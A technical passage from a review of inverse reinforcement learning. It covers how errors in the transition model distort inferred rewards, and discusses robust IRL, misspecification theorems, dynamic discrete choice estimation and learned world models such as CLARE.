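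They measure the mismatch by the L1 distance between the two transition models. For a given state and action, this adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities of each next state. The overall distance d is the largest such sum, and lies between 0 and 2. For a shortcut that fails half the time in one model and a tenth of the time in the other, it is |0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1| = 0.8. Viano and colleagues prove that

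loss ≤ γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The loss is the difference in true return between the policy the learner ends up with and the one it would have learned if the demonstrator had acted under the learner's dynamics. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, an infinite horizon with discounting, exactly known visitation frequencies, and a policy that can match them.

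The bound's usefulness depends on the discount factor. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the distance is 0.01, which means moving half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 and the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the largest possible return is 100, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

An example in the paper shows where the loss comes from. The agent makes one choice and then stays permanently in either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward −1. The first action always leads the learner to the good state, but it leads the demonstrator to the bad state with probability ε. The second action always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator picks the first action every time, so it ends up in the bad state on a fraction ε of runs. The learner can match these frequencies only by choosing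 the second action on a fraction ε of runs. With ε = 0.1, this lowers the learner's return by a fifth.

Viano and colleagues call their bound tight based on this example. The loss in the example grows in proportion to the distance between the models, but it equals γd/(1 − γ), which is 1 − γ times the bound, or a hundredth of it at γ = 0.99.

They also give a test for whether any policy can match the demonstrator's frequencies. They write the requirement as linear equations in the action probabilities and compare the ranks of two matrices to check that a solution exists. As published, the test doesn't require the probabilities to be non-negative. The case in the last row of the table above would therefore pass even though no policy matches, because taking the shortcut with probability 2 and the long road with probability −1 solves the equations.

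### Planning against an opponent

Viano and colleagues propose a remedy that attributes some of the demonstrator's bad outcomes to an imaginary opponent. At each step, the learner's policy picks the action with probability α. Otherwise, the opponent picks the action that is worst for the learner. The learner computes the state-visitation frequencies of this mixture in its own transition model, compares them with the demonstrator's, adjusts the reward, and recomputes the best strategies for both players. When the process converges, the learner keeps its own policy and discards the opponent.

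In the example with the good and bad states, an opponent with an ε share of control accounts for exactly the failures that the demonstrator suffered. The learner can then pick the first action every time, with zero loss. This depends on giving the opponent the right amount of control. Viano and colleagues suggest setting its share to about half the L1 distance between the two models, which requires at least a rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics. Their general bound for the robust method is looser than the one for standard maximum causal entropy IRL because it adds a term for the opponent, so the support for the method comes mainly from examples and experiments.

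The experiments used four gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the cells of a square grid, and a fifth grid where the reward depends on nearby coloured objects. Each move had some probability of sending the agent to a random cell. This probability ranged from 0 to 20 percent for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10 percent for the learner, so the L1 distance between their transition models reached almost 0.4. The standard method's return fell steadily as the demonstrator's environment became noisier than the learner's. The robust method's return stayed much closer to that of an agent that knew the true reward, though it was sometimes slightly lower than the standard method's when the demonstrator's noise was low. A version for continuous states also beat its standard counterpart on a single task, averaged over five runs.

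The comparison makes the robust method look somewhat better than it would in practice. Viano and colleagues tried opponent shares of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent and plotted the best one for each setting in their main results, and the best share changed with the learner's noise. They could score the policies because they had written the true reward themselves, but someone applying the method would not have that reward. Viano and colleagues report that too small a share brings back the standard method's decline, while too large a share slightly reduces performance. The learner also still needs a full model of its own environment, which it uses in every round.

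### How wrong the reward can be

A learner can perform fairly well even when the reward it infers is wrong. Suppose the learner in the shortcut example really does have a better car, which ends up in the ditch only 10 percent of the time. Matching the driver's ditch visits makes it take the shortcut on every trip. Under the driver's true reward this earns 0.72 a trip, against 1 for the long road, which is a tolerable loss. Under the inferred reward, however, the ditch is better than anything else in the world. A bound on the loss does not cover what happens when someone uses that reward to plan elsewhere.

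In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) study the error in the reward itself. They describe a learner by its behavioural model, a rule that maps each reward to the policy a demonstrator with that reward would follow. The learner returns a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under this rule. If the demonstrator follows a different rule, the learner's rule is misspecified. The learner's rule is robust to this error if the learner is still certain to find a reward equivalent to the true one. The transition model is part of the rule, so a wrong T is one kind of misspecification.

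Their results depend on an ambiguity that arises when rewards can depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Suppose the driver gets a reward of g for reaching the goal by the shortcut, where g can differ from the 1 he gets by the long road. If the shortcut fails half the time, his choice depends only on the average of g and r. We can infer only that g + r = −0.77 from his taking it on 20 percent of trips. The values g = 1 and r = −1.77 fit, and so do g = 100 and r = −100.77. Skalse and Abate call a change from one such pair to another S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between next states (S′) without changing any action's expected reward.

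Two rewards that give the shortcut the same expected value under one set of odds can give it different values under another. With g = 100 and r = −100.77, raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent increases the shortcut's value from −0.39 to 1.62, and the driver now prefers it to the long road. With g = −100 and r = 99.23, the same change lowers its value to −2.38. An error of one percentage point is therefore enough to separate two rewards that looked identical, and a smaller error can do the same if g and r are larger in magnitude.

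*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards with a STARC metric. The metric removes the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies (potential shaping, S′-redistribution and scale), then takes half the ordinary distance between what is left. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5, where the two rankings are largely unrelated.

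Their theorem has two conditions:

- The learner's behavioural model gives the same policy for any two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution.
- The learner's transition model differs from the demonstrator's for at least one state and action, by any amount.

When both conditions hold, the learner has no guarantee of finding a reward within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. This is true whether one compares the rewards under the learner's transition model, the demonstrator's or some third model. Maximum causal entropy IRL meets the first condition, as do methods that assume optimal behaviour or Boltzmann-rational behaviour, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value.

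The proof uses a further result that two rewards can produce identical behaviour under one transition model and rank policies in opposite orders under another, however similar the two models are. Suppose the demonstrator's true reward is one of a pair that produces identical behaviour under the demonstrator's model but opposite orders under the learner's, and compare rewards under the learner's model. The learner sees the same behaviour whichever reward is true, so it infers the same reward. Since the two candidates are at distance 1, the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from one of them. If rewards are compared under the demonstrator's model, the roles of the two models are reversed.

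Changing the behavioural model is unlikely to help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the problem carries over to any policy computed from the optimal Q-function, because S′-redistribution leaves that function unchanged. An error in the discount factor has the same effect as an error in T. By contrast, an error in the demonstrator's assumed level of randomness only rescales the inferred reward.

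A small error in the transition model causes a proportionally small loss according to Viano and colleagues, but removes every useful guarantee according to Skalse and Abate. The results differ because they concern different things. Viano and colleagues consider the learner's return, which is similar to the demonstrator's because the two visit the same states, whatever reward the learner has inferred. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, including ones that neither the learner nor the demonstrator has followed.

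Skalse and Abate's result also describes the worst case, so a single badly chosen pair of rewards can break the guarantee even if the learner would do well for most others. They say that restricting the rewards the learner considers might avoid the problem, if the true reward is still among them, and that a less demanding measure of distance might allow weaker guarantees. Their papers contain no experiments on wrong transition models, but they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues on models of human irrationality, where a wrong model caused large errors in the reward and a less wrong one caused smaller errors.

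The original shortcut example is a restricted case of this kind, because the goal is worth 1 however the driver gets there and r is the only unknown. If the learner fits the driver's choices but puts the chance of the ditch at 49 percent instead of 50, it infers r = −1.83 instead of −1.77, which hardly matters. But the formula divides by the believed chance, so the damage depends on how large the error is relative to the chance. If the true chance were 2 percent and the driver still took the shortcut on one trip in five, the correct r would be −68. A learner that put the chance at 1 percent would also be off by one percentage point, but it would infer −138.

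## Can the transition model be estimated from the demonstrations?

Demonstrations record what happened after each action as well as which action the demonstrator chose, so a learner can try to extract the transition model from them. The simplest way has two steps. The learner first counts transitions:

T̂(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a).

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the demonstrator took action a in state s, and N(s,a,s') is the number of those times that the next state was s'. The learner then runs the standard algorithm with the estimate T̂ in place of T.

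### Ten shortcuts

Suppose the learner in the shortcut example has records of 50 trips, and the driver took the shortcut on ten of them. That share matches the driver's true probability of taking the shortcut, so any error in the inferred reward comes from the estimated chance of landing in the ditch. If five of the ten shortcuts succeeded, the learner infers the correct ditch reward of −1.77. If seven succeeded, it estimates a 30 percent chance of the ditch and infers −3.6. If three succeeded, it estimates 70 percent and infers −1.0. When the true chance is 50 percent, ten shortcuts split at least this unevenly about a third of the time, so errors of this size would not be unusual.

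The estimate of r improves slowly with more data. After n shortcuts, the noise in the odds gives r a standard error of about 2.8/√n, so bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 770 shortcuts, or more than 3,800 trips. Rare outcomes are even harder to estimate. If the shortcut failed only 2 percent of the time, there would be an 82 percent chance of seeing no ditch in ten shortcuts. The learner would then estimate the chance of the ditch as zero, and the ditch's reward would drop out of the calculation. A common fix is to add a few imaginary observations of every outcome before counting, which keeps the estimates above zero. But for an action the demonstrator never took, the estimate is based entirely on imaginary observations.

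A learner that counts the odds from the demonstrations also can't check them against the same trips, as it could if they came from elsewhere, because the ditch visits it predicts will always match those in the data. With seven successes out of ten, it predicts six ditch visits per hundred trips, the same rate as the three in fifty in the data. Maximum likelihood and feature matching now also give the same answer, −3.6, because the outcomes in the data fit the estimated model perfectly. Setting some trips aside restores the check but leaves fewer to count.

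### What good demonstrators leave out

For a given state and action, the recorded outcomes are a fair sample from T as long as the state includes everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. But the demonstrator decides which states and actions appear in the sample. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that an expert's data show only desired behaviour in desired states, which is often not enough to estimate an accurate transition model.

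In the shortcut example, the shortage is worst when the driver strongly dislikes the ditch. If the ditch had a reward of −10, he would take the shortcut on only 0.4 percent of trips. The learner would need about 2,500 trips to see ten shortcuts, and 50 trips would probably contain none. With so few shortcuts to observe, the learner gets a poor estimate of the probability of landing in the ditch, which it needs to work out how much the driver dislikes the ditch.

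The gap may do little harm if the learner only has to predict what the same driver will do on the same roads, since he will keep avoiding the shortcut. It matters when roadworks slow the long road and a navigation system has to decide whether the shortcut is now worth the risk.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists have estimated transition models together with preferences since the 1980s, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. This problem is small enough to show the whole method.

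Zurcher supplied about ten years of maintenance records for 162 buses, of which Rust used 104 in the estimation. The state is a bus's mileage since its last engine replacement. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine, which costs more to run as it ages, or replaces it for about $8,000. The running costs include the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Nobody had recorded those losses, so Rust inferred the costs from Zurcher's decisions.

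The only random part of the transition model is how far a bus runs in a month. A replacement resets the mileage to zero, and the bus then accumulates miles as before. Every month in the records is therefore a sample from the same distribution, including months without a replacement, so the effect of replacement can be estimated even at mileages where the demonstrator never chose it. This is an approximation. Rust notes that the company moved its older buses to quieter routes, and he restricted the sample to groups of buses with similar use.

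Rust first tried a version with an exact solution, which requires monthly mileage to follow an exponential distribution. That distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, but in the data the standard deviation was less than a third of the mean. Under the exact solution, Zurcher would also replace every engine at the same mileage, but he actually replaced them at mileages ranging from about 82,000 to 387,000.

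To explain the spread, Rust assumed that Zurcher also acted on private reasons, meaning information missing from the records. This assumption leads to the same equations as maximum causal entropy IRL. The demonstrator picks the action with the highest total value Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) represents the private reasons and is drawn afresh each time with mean zero. The resulting choice probabilities, which economists call logit choice, are the policy in soft value iteration, and the expected total value of the chosen action is the soft value V(s). In the shortcut example, the fork is worth 1.22 to the driver, more than either road, because he takes the shortcut only on days when he has an extra reason to.

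The equations also assume that the private reasons affect the next state only through the action. Rust calls this conditional independence and admits that it is a strong assumption. If the driver takes the shortcut only in dry weather, when it fails 20 percent of the time, a learner without weather data will estimate a 20 percent failure rate for all days. It will then infer a ditch reward of −5.9, even if the shortcut is so dangerous in the rain that anyone would avoid it.

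Under conditional independence, the probability of the data is a product with two factors for each step:

likelihood = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

The second factor doesn't involve the reward, so the learner can estimate T from that factor alone. In the bus data, the estimated probability of each size of mileage increase is the share of months in which it occurred. The learner then holds T̂ fixed and chooses the reward that makes the actions most probable. This is the two-step method again, with maximum likelihood in the second step.

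The second step uses what Rust calls the nested fixed point algorithm. An outer loop tries values for the reward parameters. For each set of values, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, and the resulting policy gives the likelihood of the observed choices. The outer loop uses the likelihood and its derivatives to choose better values.

The inner loop uses Newton's method, which needs only a few steps even when the discount factor is close to 1. Each step solves a system of linear equations, which takes on the order of |S|³ operations according to Rawat and Rust, so the method suits problems with few states. In Rust's timing test, the problem had 90 states, and one evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

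### Planning without solving the planning problem

The nested fixed point algorithm still solves a planning problem for every candidate reward. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid this. Their starting point is that the demonstrator has already solved the planning problem, and the solution is visible in the choices. With logit choice,

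log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a').

If the driver takes the long road four times as often as the shortcut, the long road is worth log 4 more to him. Hotz and Miller proved that choice probabilities also determine these differences in value for other distributions of private reasons, though the formula is more complicated.

The estimator begins by counting both choices and transitions, which gives π̂ and T̂. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s,a), the learner next computes the features it expects to accumulate from each state and action onwards under the demonstrator's own policy:

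R(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) Σ π̂(a'|s') R(s',a').

The weights θ don't appear in this equation, so the learner solves it only once. A similar equation adds up the private reasons behind future choices:

e(s,a) = γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) Σ π̂(a'|s') [−log π̂(a'|s') + e(s',a')].

The term −log π̂ is the average private reason for an action over the times the demonstrator chooses it. It is large for rare actions, because he chooses those only when he has a strong private reason. The value of each action is then θ·R(s,a) + e(s,a), and the learner can find θ with an ordinary logit regression on the observed choices. With ten features, the learner solves eleven systems of linear equations, however many values of θ it tries.

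In the shortcut example there are no later choices, so e is zero and R just counts expected visits. The long road gives one expected goal visit, while the shortcut, with the correct odds, gives half an expected goal visit and half an expected ditch visit. Setting 1 − (0.5 + 0.5r) equal to log 4 gives r = −1.77, as before.

Hotz and Miller applied their method to contraceptive choices among married couples in a 1975 survey. Each couple chose between no contraception, a temporary method and sterilisation, and the state included the dates of all past births, so solving the planning problem repeatedly would have been too expensive. Sterilisation made the problem easier because it is irreversible. Once a couple has chosen it, no contraceptive decisions remain, and the value of the future follows directly from the children they already have. The soft value of any other state is then

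V(s) = Q(s, sterilise) − log π(sterilise|s).

If a tenth of couples in some state choose sterilisation, having every option is worth log 10, or about 2.3, more than having sterilisation alone. The learner can therefore estimate the value of next year's state from the choices couples make that year, without looking further ahead. It still needs T̂ for the probability of a birth under each method of contraception.

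### What the first stage costs

The method needs data on every state that the calculation reaches. Hotz and Miller warn that some combinations of history and choice may be rare or missing in any finite sample, and that the estimator can then fail. They suggest averaging over similar histories, which introduces a bias, and combining several such estimates to remove it. A method that solves the planning problem can in principle use records of only the first few periods of a decision problem, if the analyst is confident about the form of the rest.

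Even where data exist, the logarithm magnifies errors in small frequencies. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 2 percent of the time and the learner has 50 observations of that state. If the action appears once, −log π̂ is 3.9, and if it appears twice, 3.2. If it never appears, which happens 36 percent of the time, −log π̂ is infinite. These errors shrink as the sample grows, and the reward estimate converges to the truth. Rawat and Rust note, however, that this estimate is less precise than the nested fixed point estimate.

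As Rawat and Rust describe it, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced this problem by repeating the second stage. Their method estimates θ from the counted choice probabilities, computes the choice probabilities that this θ implies, and uses those to estimate θ again. It works because the demonstrator's policy is the best one for his reward, and a small change to the best policy hardly changes its value. Errors in π̂ therefore have almost no effect on the estimated θ in large samples. If the repetitions converge, they give the same estimate as the nested fixed point algorithm applied to the choices, usually with less computation.

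Repeating the inference doesn't remove the noise in the estimated transition model, T̂. The demonstrator has optimised his choices but not the transition probabilities, so an error in estimating them changes the values in direct proportion. A learner that saw seven successes in ten attempts will infer −3.6 in every round.

### Fitting the reward and the dynamics together

The two-step method estimates T only from outcomes, but the demonstrator's choices also contain information about it. Suppose the learner somehow knew that the ditch reward was −1.77. It could then infer that the driver, who took the shortcut on 20 percent of trips, faced a 50 percent chance of the ditch. If the learner also saw seven of ten shortcuts succeed, it would estimate a 30 percent chance from the outcomes alone. Maximising the likelihood of the 50 choices and ten outcomes together gives 42 percent, which is much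 closer to the truth.

Herman and colleagues use this information when the reward is unknown as well. They adjust the reward and the transition model together to maximise

Σ [log π(aₜ|sₜ) + log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)].

Their objective is the logarithm of the likelihood that Rust wrote down in 1987, whose choice probabilities also depend on the transition parameters, although they present the problem as new. They add a version for IRL, with a gradient for every parameter and the option of a separate model of the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics.

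The gradient of the transition term is simple, because it only compares predicted outcomes with observed ones. The choice term is harder, since changing T changes the value of every action that might lead to the affected states. For any parameter θᵢ of the reward or the transition model,

∂log π(a|s)/∂θᵢ = ∂Q(s,a)/∂θᵢ − Σ π(a'|s) ∂Q(s,a')/∂θᵢ.

An action becomes more probable if the change raises its value by more than the average for that state. The derivative of Q has three parts:

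∂Q(s,a)/∂θᵢ = ∂r(s,a)/∂θᵢ + γ Σ [∂T(s'|s,a)/∂θᵢ] V(s') + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Σ π(a'|s') ∂Q(s',a')/∂θᵢ.

The first part is the direct effect on the reward. The second is the effect of changing the transition probabilities, which makes better or worse states more likely. In the shortcut example, this second part equals r − 1, or −2.77, so each extra percentage point in the chance of ending up in the ditch lowers the shortcut's value by 0.028. The third part carries effects on later states back to the current state.

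Herman and colleagues start from the counted model. In each round they solve the soft Bellman equation, compute these derivatives by repeated sweeps, and update all the parameters at once. They prove that the sweeps converge to a unique answer, but the proof doesn't cover the outer search, which could stop at a local optimum.

### The satellite-image experiments

They tested the method on a navigation task drawn from a satellite image. An agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. On open ground a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to the left or right. In forest it succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends at random in one of the other neighbouring cells or the current one. The agent must therefore weigh short routes through the forest against longer but more reliable ones around it. The reward has two features, image brightness (which favours roads)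 and the goal, and each has a true weight of 6.

The learner was given the locations of forest cells but not the effect of forest on movement. It estimated five outcome probabilities for each direction on each kind of ground and five more for staying, for a total of 45 transition parameters. Herman and colleagues compared this learner with maximum causal entropy IRL run on the transition model estimated from counts, and with relative entropy IRL, which reweights samples.

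The joint method assigned higher probability to new demonstrations than either alternative, and the difference was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. Its transition model and policy were also closer to the true ones. In the second experiment, each method's reward and transition model were used to compute a new policy on a different satellite image. The joint method again did best, and the differences were significant at least for sets of more than 12 demonstrations. The paper gives the sizes of the improvements only in plots.

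These conditions favour the method because the simulated demonstrator knew the true dynamics and followed exactly the policy formula that the learner assumed. None of the measures compares the inferred reward with the true one. The transfer experiment comes closest, but it transfers the reward and the transition model together, so errors in the two can still partly cancel. Pairing the inferred reward with the true dynamics of the second image would have been a stricter test.

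### Can the errors hide in each other?

The objection to joint fitting is that the learner can explain the same choice by changing either the reward or the odds. A driver may avoid a shortcut because of a large chance of a mildly unpleasant ditch or a small chance of a dreadful one. In the shortcut example, when r is unknown, some value of r fits the driver's choices perfectly for any chance of the ditch. Only the outcomes therefore determine the odds, and joint fitting gains nothing. Seven successes in ten give a 30 percent chance of the ditch and an r of −3.6, the same estimates as the two-step method.

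Rawat and Rust use a parameter count to argue that even knowing the policy exactly would leave most of the parameters of the reward, transition model and discount factor undetermined. With 100 states and five actions, a policy contains 400 free numbers. By their count, the reward, transition model and discount factor together contain 50,401, even after the analyst has fixed the reward of one action in each state.

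Recorded outcomes are one restraint on the transition model, which is penalised if it doesn't fit them. But they provide no information about actions that the demonstrator never took, so the restraint there has to come from parameters that several situations share. Suppose the driver also passes a second fork, where a shortcut leads past an equally bad ditch. The learner has watched the first shortcut often enough to establish that it fails half the time, and therefore that r is −1.77. If the driver takes the second shortcut on 40 percent of trips, the learner can infer that the chance of the ditch there must be about 15 percent, without seeing any outcomes from that shortcut.

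The satellite-image task has the same advantage on a larger scale. Two reward weights and 45 transition parameters have to account for the choices in every cell of the grid, so the learner can't fit each choice separately. Herman and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator's beliefs match the true dynamics, which economists call rational expectations. Without this assumption, the belief parameters would appear only in the choice term, and the outcomes could not be used to correct them. The benefit of joint fitting therefore depends on assumptions about what stays the same across situations, and the ditch calculation would give the wrong odds if the second ditch were deeper than the first.

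### Leaving the transition model out

In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) use the recorded transitions without estimating the transition model T. Their first method assumes that the reward and the Q-function are both weighted sums of known features. It uses a least-squares formula from temporal-difference learning to convert reward weights into Q-function weights, based on the recorded sequence of states and actions. It then picks the reward weights that make the demonstrator's choices most probable. Their second method fits a Q-function directly to the choices, without estimating a reward.

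They tested both methods on blackjack, a 32 × 32 gridworld and noughts and crosses, with between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations. In blackjack the first method lost less than all of its competitors, even though they were given the true dynamics. In the gridworld the second did slightly better than the rest when data were scarce.

The maximum entropy method in the comparison knew the dynamics but didn't improve with more data in either task. Something else must have limited its performance, so the comparison doesn't show that knowing the dynamics is worthless. Tossou and Dimitrakakis suggest that their methods did well because their objective has a single best solution that an optimiser can reliably find.

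They also scored the policies on the task the demonstrator had performed, which doesn't test whether an inferred reward would work elsewhere. The second method doesn't produce a reward. To get one from its Q-function, the learner would have to subtract the average value of the next state, and that average depends on T.

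## Can a learned world model stand in for the real one?

Counting transitions works when the same states recur often. A robot arm with seven joints almost never returns to exactly the same angles and speeds, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Researchers therefore replace the table of counts with a neural network, called a world model. It takes a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state, typically a bell curve with a predicted centre and spread. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the recorded transitions. The network also makes predictions for states and actions missing from the recordings, but these may be wrong.

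### Both passes inside the model

The world model can replace T in both passes of MaxEnt IRL. For the backward pass, a reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy by picking actions, drawing the next states from the network, and collecting the reward that the learner currently assumes. For the forward pass, the learner runs the policy in the model and averages the features along the imagined trajectories, called rollouts. The gradient is still the demonstrator's average minus the policy's, but the policy's average now comes from the network, while the demonstrator's comes from the real world. Any difference between the network and the real world therefore enters the gradient as if it were a difference in behaviour.

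### How model errors reach the reward

A learned model's small errors build up along a rollout. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on how much the frequencies with which a policy visits each state-action pair can differ between the real system and the model. The distance between the two distributions is at most γ/(1−γ) times the model's average one-step error, where γ is the discount factor and both are measured as half the L1 distance. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so in the worst case an average error of one percentage point per step leaves the two distributions with almost no overlap.

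Optimising the policy makes the world model's errors more harmful, because it steers the agent towards states where the model wrongly predicts a good outcome. This failure is called model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze agent that teleports through walls because its world model allows it.

The shortcut example shows how exploitation can distort an inferred reward. Suppose there is a wall beside the fork. Driving into it wrecks the car, so drivers avoid it and the records contain no crashes. The network has learned the odds on both roads exactly, but it predicts that a car driven at the wall reaches the goal. Driving at the wall is then worth 1, the same as the long road, and the policy chooses the two equally often. If the reward depends only on the goal and the ditch, the learner matches the driver's ten ditch visits per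 hundred trips at r = −0.39 instead of −1.77. The fitted policy drives at the wall on 40 percent of trips. Comparing predicted outcomes with the data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the visits to the goal and the ditch both match.

A more flexible reward fails in another way. If the reward network can score the act of driving at the wall separately, the gradient for that score is the number of demonstrated visits, which is zero, minus the many visits in the learned model. Training keeps lowering the score until those visits stop, so a fact about walls ends up in the reward as a large penalty. The policy optimiser may then exploit another error in the model, and the reward has to change again. Yue and colleagues point out that the reward network also makes mistakes because the expert's data cover only a small part of the state space. They call these mistakes reward extrapolation error.

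Some world models fail by ignoring the agent's action. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 simulated control tasks. Its errors were concentrated where training data were thin, and one kind of error was a plausible future that hardly depended on the agent's actions. This is especially harmful in IRL, which infers preferences from choices between actions. A model that ignores which road the driver takes would predict a 10 percent chance of the ditch on both. The predicted ditch visits would then match the data for every value of r, so the gradient would be zero from the start and the learner would keep its first guess.

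### Penalising uncertainty

A learner with only logged data can estimate where its model's error is likely to be large, though it can't measure that error in unfamiliar places. One way is to train an ensemble of networks on the same transitions, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. During planning, the learner can then add a negative term U(s,a) to the reward, with a larger magnitude where the model is less certain. With a penalty of 5 for driving at the wall, the learner in the example infers r = −1.76, which is almost correct.

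The penalty can also distort the reward. A common choice, used by both methods below, is the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. Networks also predict a wide spread where the outcome is random, however much data they have. Suppose the shortcut, with its even odds, gets a penalty of 0.5. The driver knew the odds and was reacting only to the ditch, but the learner attributes part of the driver's reluctance to the penalty and infers r = −0.77.

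### CLARE: putting the caution into the reward

Yue and colleagues assume two sets of logged data, a small one from an expert and another of lower quality, which they call diverse data. Their method, CLARE, updates the reward by minimising

loss = Z·E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_data[β·r] + Z·ψ(r).

The first average is over rollouts in the model, the second over the expert's state–action pairs, and the third over all logged pairs. Each logged pair has its own weight β, and Z is 1 plus the average weight. The last term, ψ, keeps the rewards from growing too large. If every β is zero, the method is MaxEnt IRL inside a learned model. A positive β raises the reward of a logged pair, so the policy is more likely to stay near it.

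The user sets the weights by choosing a threshold on the ensemble's uncertainty. An expert pair above the threshold gets a negative β that exactly cancels its contribution to the expert average. CLARE spreads the cancelled weight evenly over all the logged pairs below the threshold, whichever dataset they came from. For example, if there are 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 pairs from a robot moving at random, and 1,000 pairs in each set are above the threshold, CLARE spreads a fifth of the expert's weight over the remaining 8,000 pairs. Half of those pairs are random, so 10 percent of the behaviour the policy has to match is random.

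The algorithm first trains seven networks on all the logged transitions and keeps the five that best predict held-out data. It then computes the weights once and alternates between two steps:

- It improves the policy with soft actor-critic, a neural-network relative of soft value iteration, using rollouts in the model. Each rollout starts from a logged state and lasts only five steps, which limits how far errors can compound.
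- It takes five small gradient steps on the reward.

Yue and colleagues report that this settles down within an hour on one graphics card, after five to ten rounds.

Their guarantee limits how much worse the policy is than the expert under the true reward:

loss in return ≤ C·E_model[D(T,T̂)] + 2·D(policy's visits in the model, expert data) + 2·D(expert data, expert's true visits),

where D is half the L1 distance and C = 2γ/(1−γ). The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and rewards between −1 and 1, and it measures return as an average per step. The first term is small if the policy stays where the model is accurate, and the second is small if it copies the expert. CLARE's weights come from minimising the sum of the two.

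At γ = 0.99, C is 198, so an average model error of one percentage point adds 1.98 to the bound, almost the largest possible loss of 2. The theorem supports moving weight away from uncertain pairs, but it guarantees little about how well any particular policy performs. Computing the ideal weights also requires the true model error, and CLARE uses the ensemble's estimate instead.

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on D4RL, a public collection of logged data from simulated robots. The table gives average scores with 10,000 expert pairs and no other data. IQ-Learn is a model-free IRL method. For the baseline in the last column, they ran MaxEnt IRL in a learned model and used COMBO, an existing offline reinforcement learning method, to optimise the policy.

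| Robot | Score of the expert data | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning | MaxEnt IRL with COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 2,445 | 1,666 | 23 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,854 | 1,436 | 35 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 375 | 1,798 | 48 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 3,751 | 242 | 0 |

COMBO is designed to be cautious about unfamiliar states, so the last column suggests that a cautious policy optimiser is not enough when the reward is also changing. The evidence is limited because researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method.

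The diverse data helped only when they were fairly good. Adding 5,000 pairs from a mediocre policy to 5,000 expert pairs raised the Half-Cheetah score from 1,714 to 4,889. Adding 5,000 random pairs instead lowered the score from 1,714 to 1,114 and made little difference on the other three robots.

CLARE's scores also depend on its uncertainty threshold. For Walker2d with random data, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the score from 2,990 to 1,083. For each experiment, Yue and colleagues tried three thresholds and picked the one with the highest score, which requires the true reward. Someone applying CLARE to a real problem would have to choose the threshold without knowing that reward. The same problem arises in choosing the opponent's share of control in the method of Viano and colleagues.

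They also used an inferred reward to train a new policy in the real simulator, and training was more stable than with the true reward. They attribute this to the caution built into the inferred reward. This caution is useful for control, but it makes it harder to tell from the reward what the expert wants, because a low value can mean either that the expert avoids a state or that the dataset contains little data about it.

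### Maximum likelihood with a separate penalty

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, keep the penalty separate from the reward. Their method has two levels. At the lower level, the policy π_θ maximises the reward r_θ plus the penalty U plus entropy, all inside the learned model. At the upper level, the learner chooses the reward weights θ that make the expert's actions most probable:

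maximise E_expert[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)].

To get a usable gradient, they replace the model's average value of the next state with the value of the state the expert actually reached. This is the third use of the transition model described earlier, and with a learned model it changes the objective by

γ/(1−γ) × E_expert[Σ (T̂(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)) V(s')].

The average includes only states and actions the expert visits, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transition data need to cover only those. The remaining gradient is the usual difference between demonstrations and rollouts. In each round, the algorithm slightly improves the policy inside the model, draws one expert trajectory and one rollout, and adjusts the reward weights by the difference.

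With enough transitions from the states and actions the expert visits, the likelihood provably comes within ε of the best achievable. The number of transitions required grows in proportion to 1/ε². If the reward is linear in known features, the algorithm can't get stuck at a poor local optimum.

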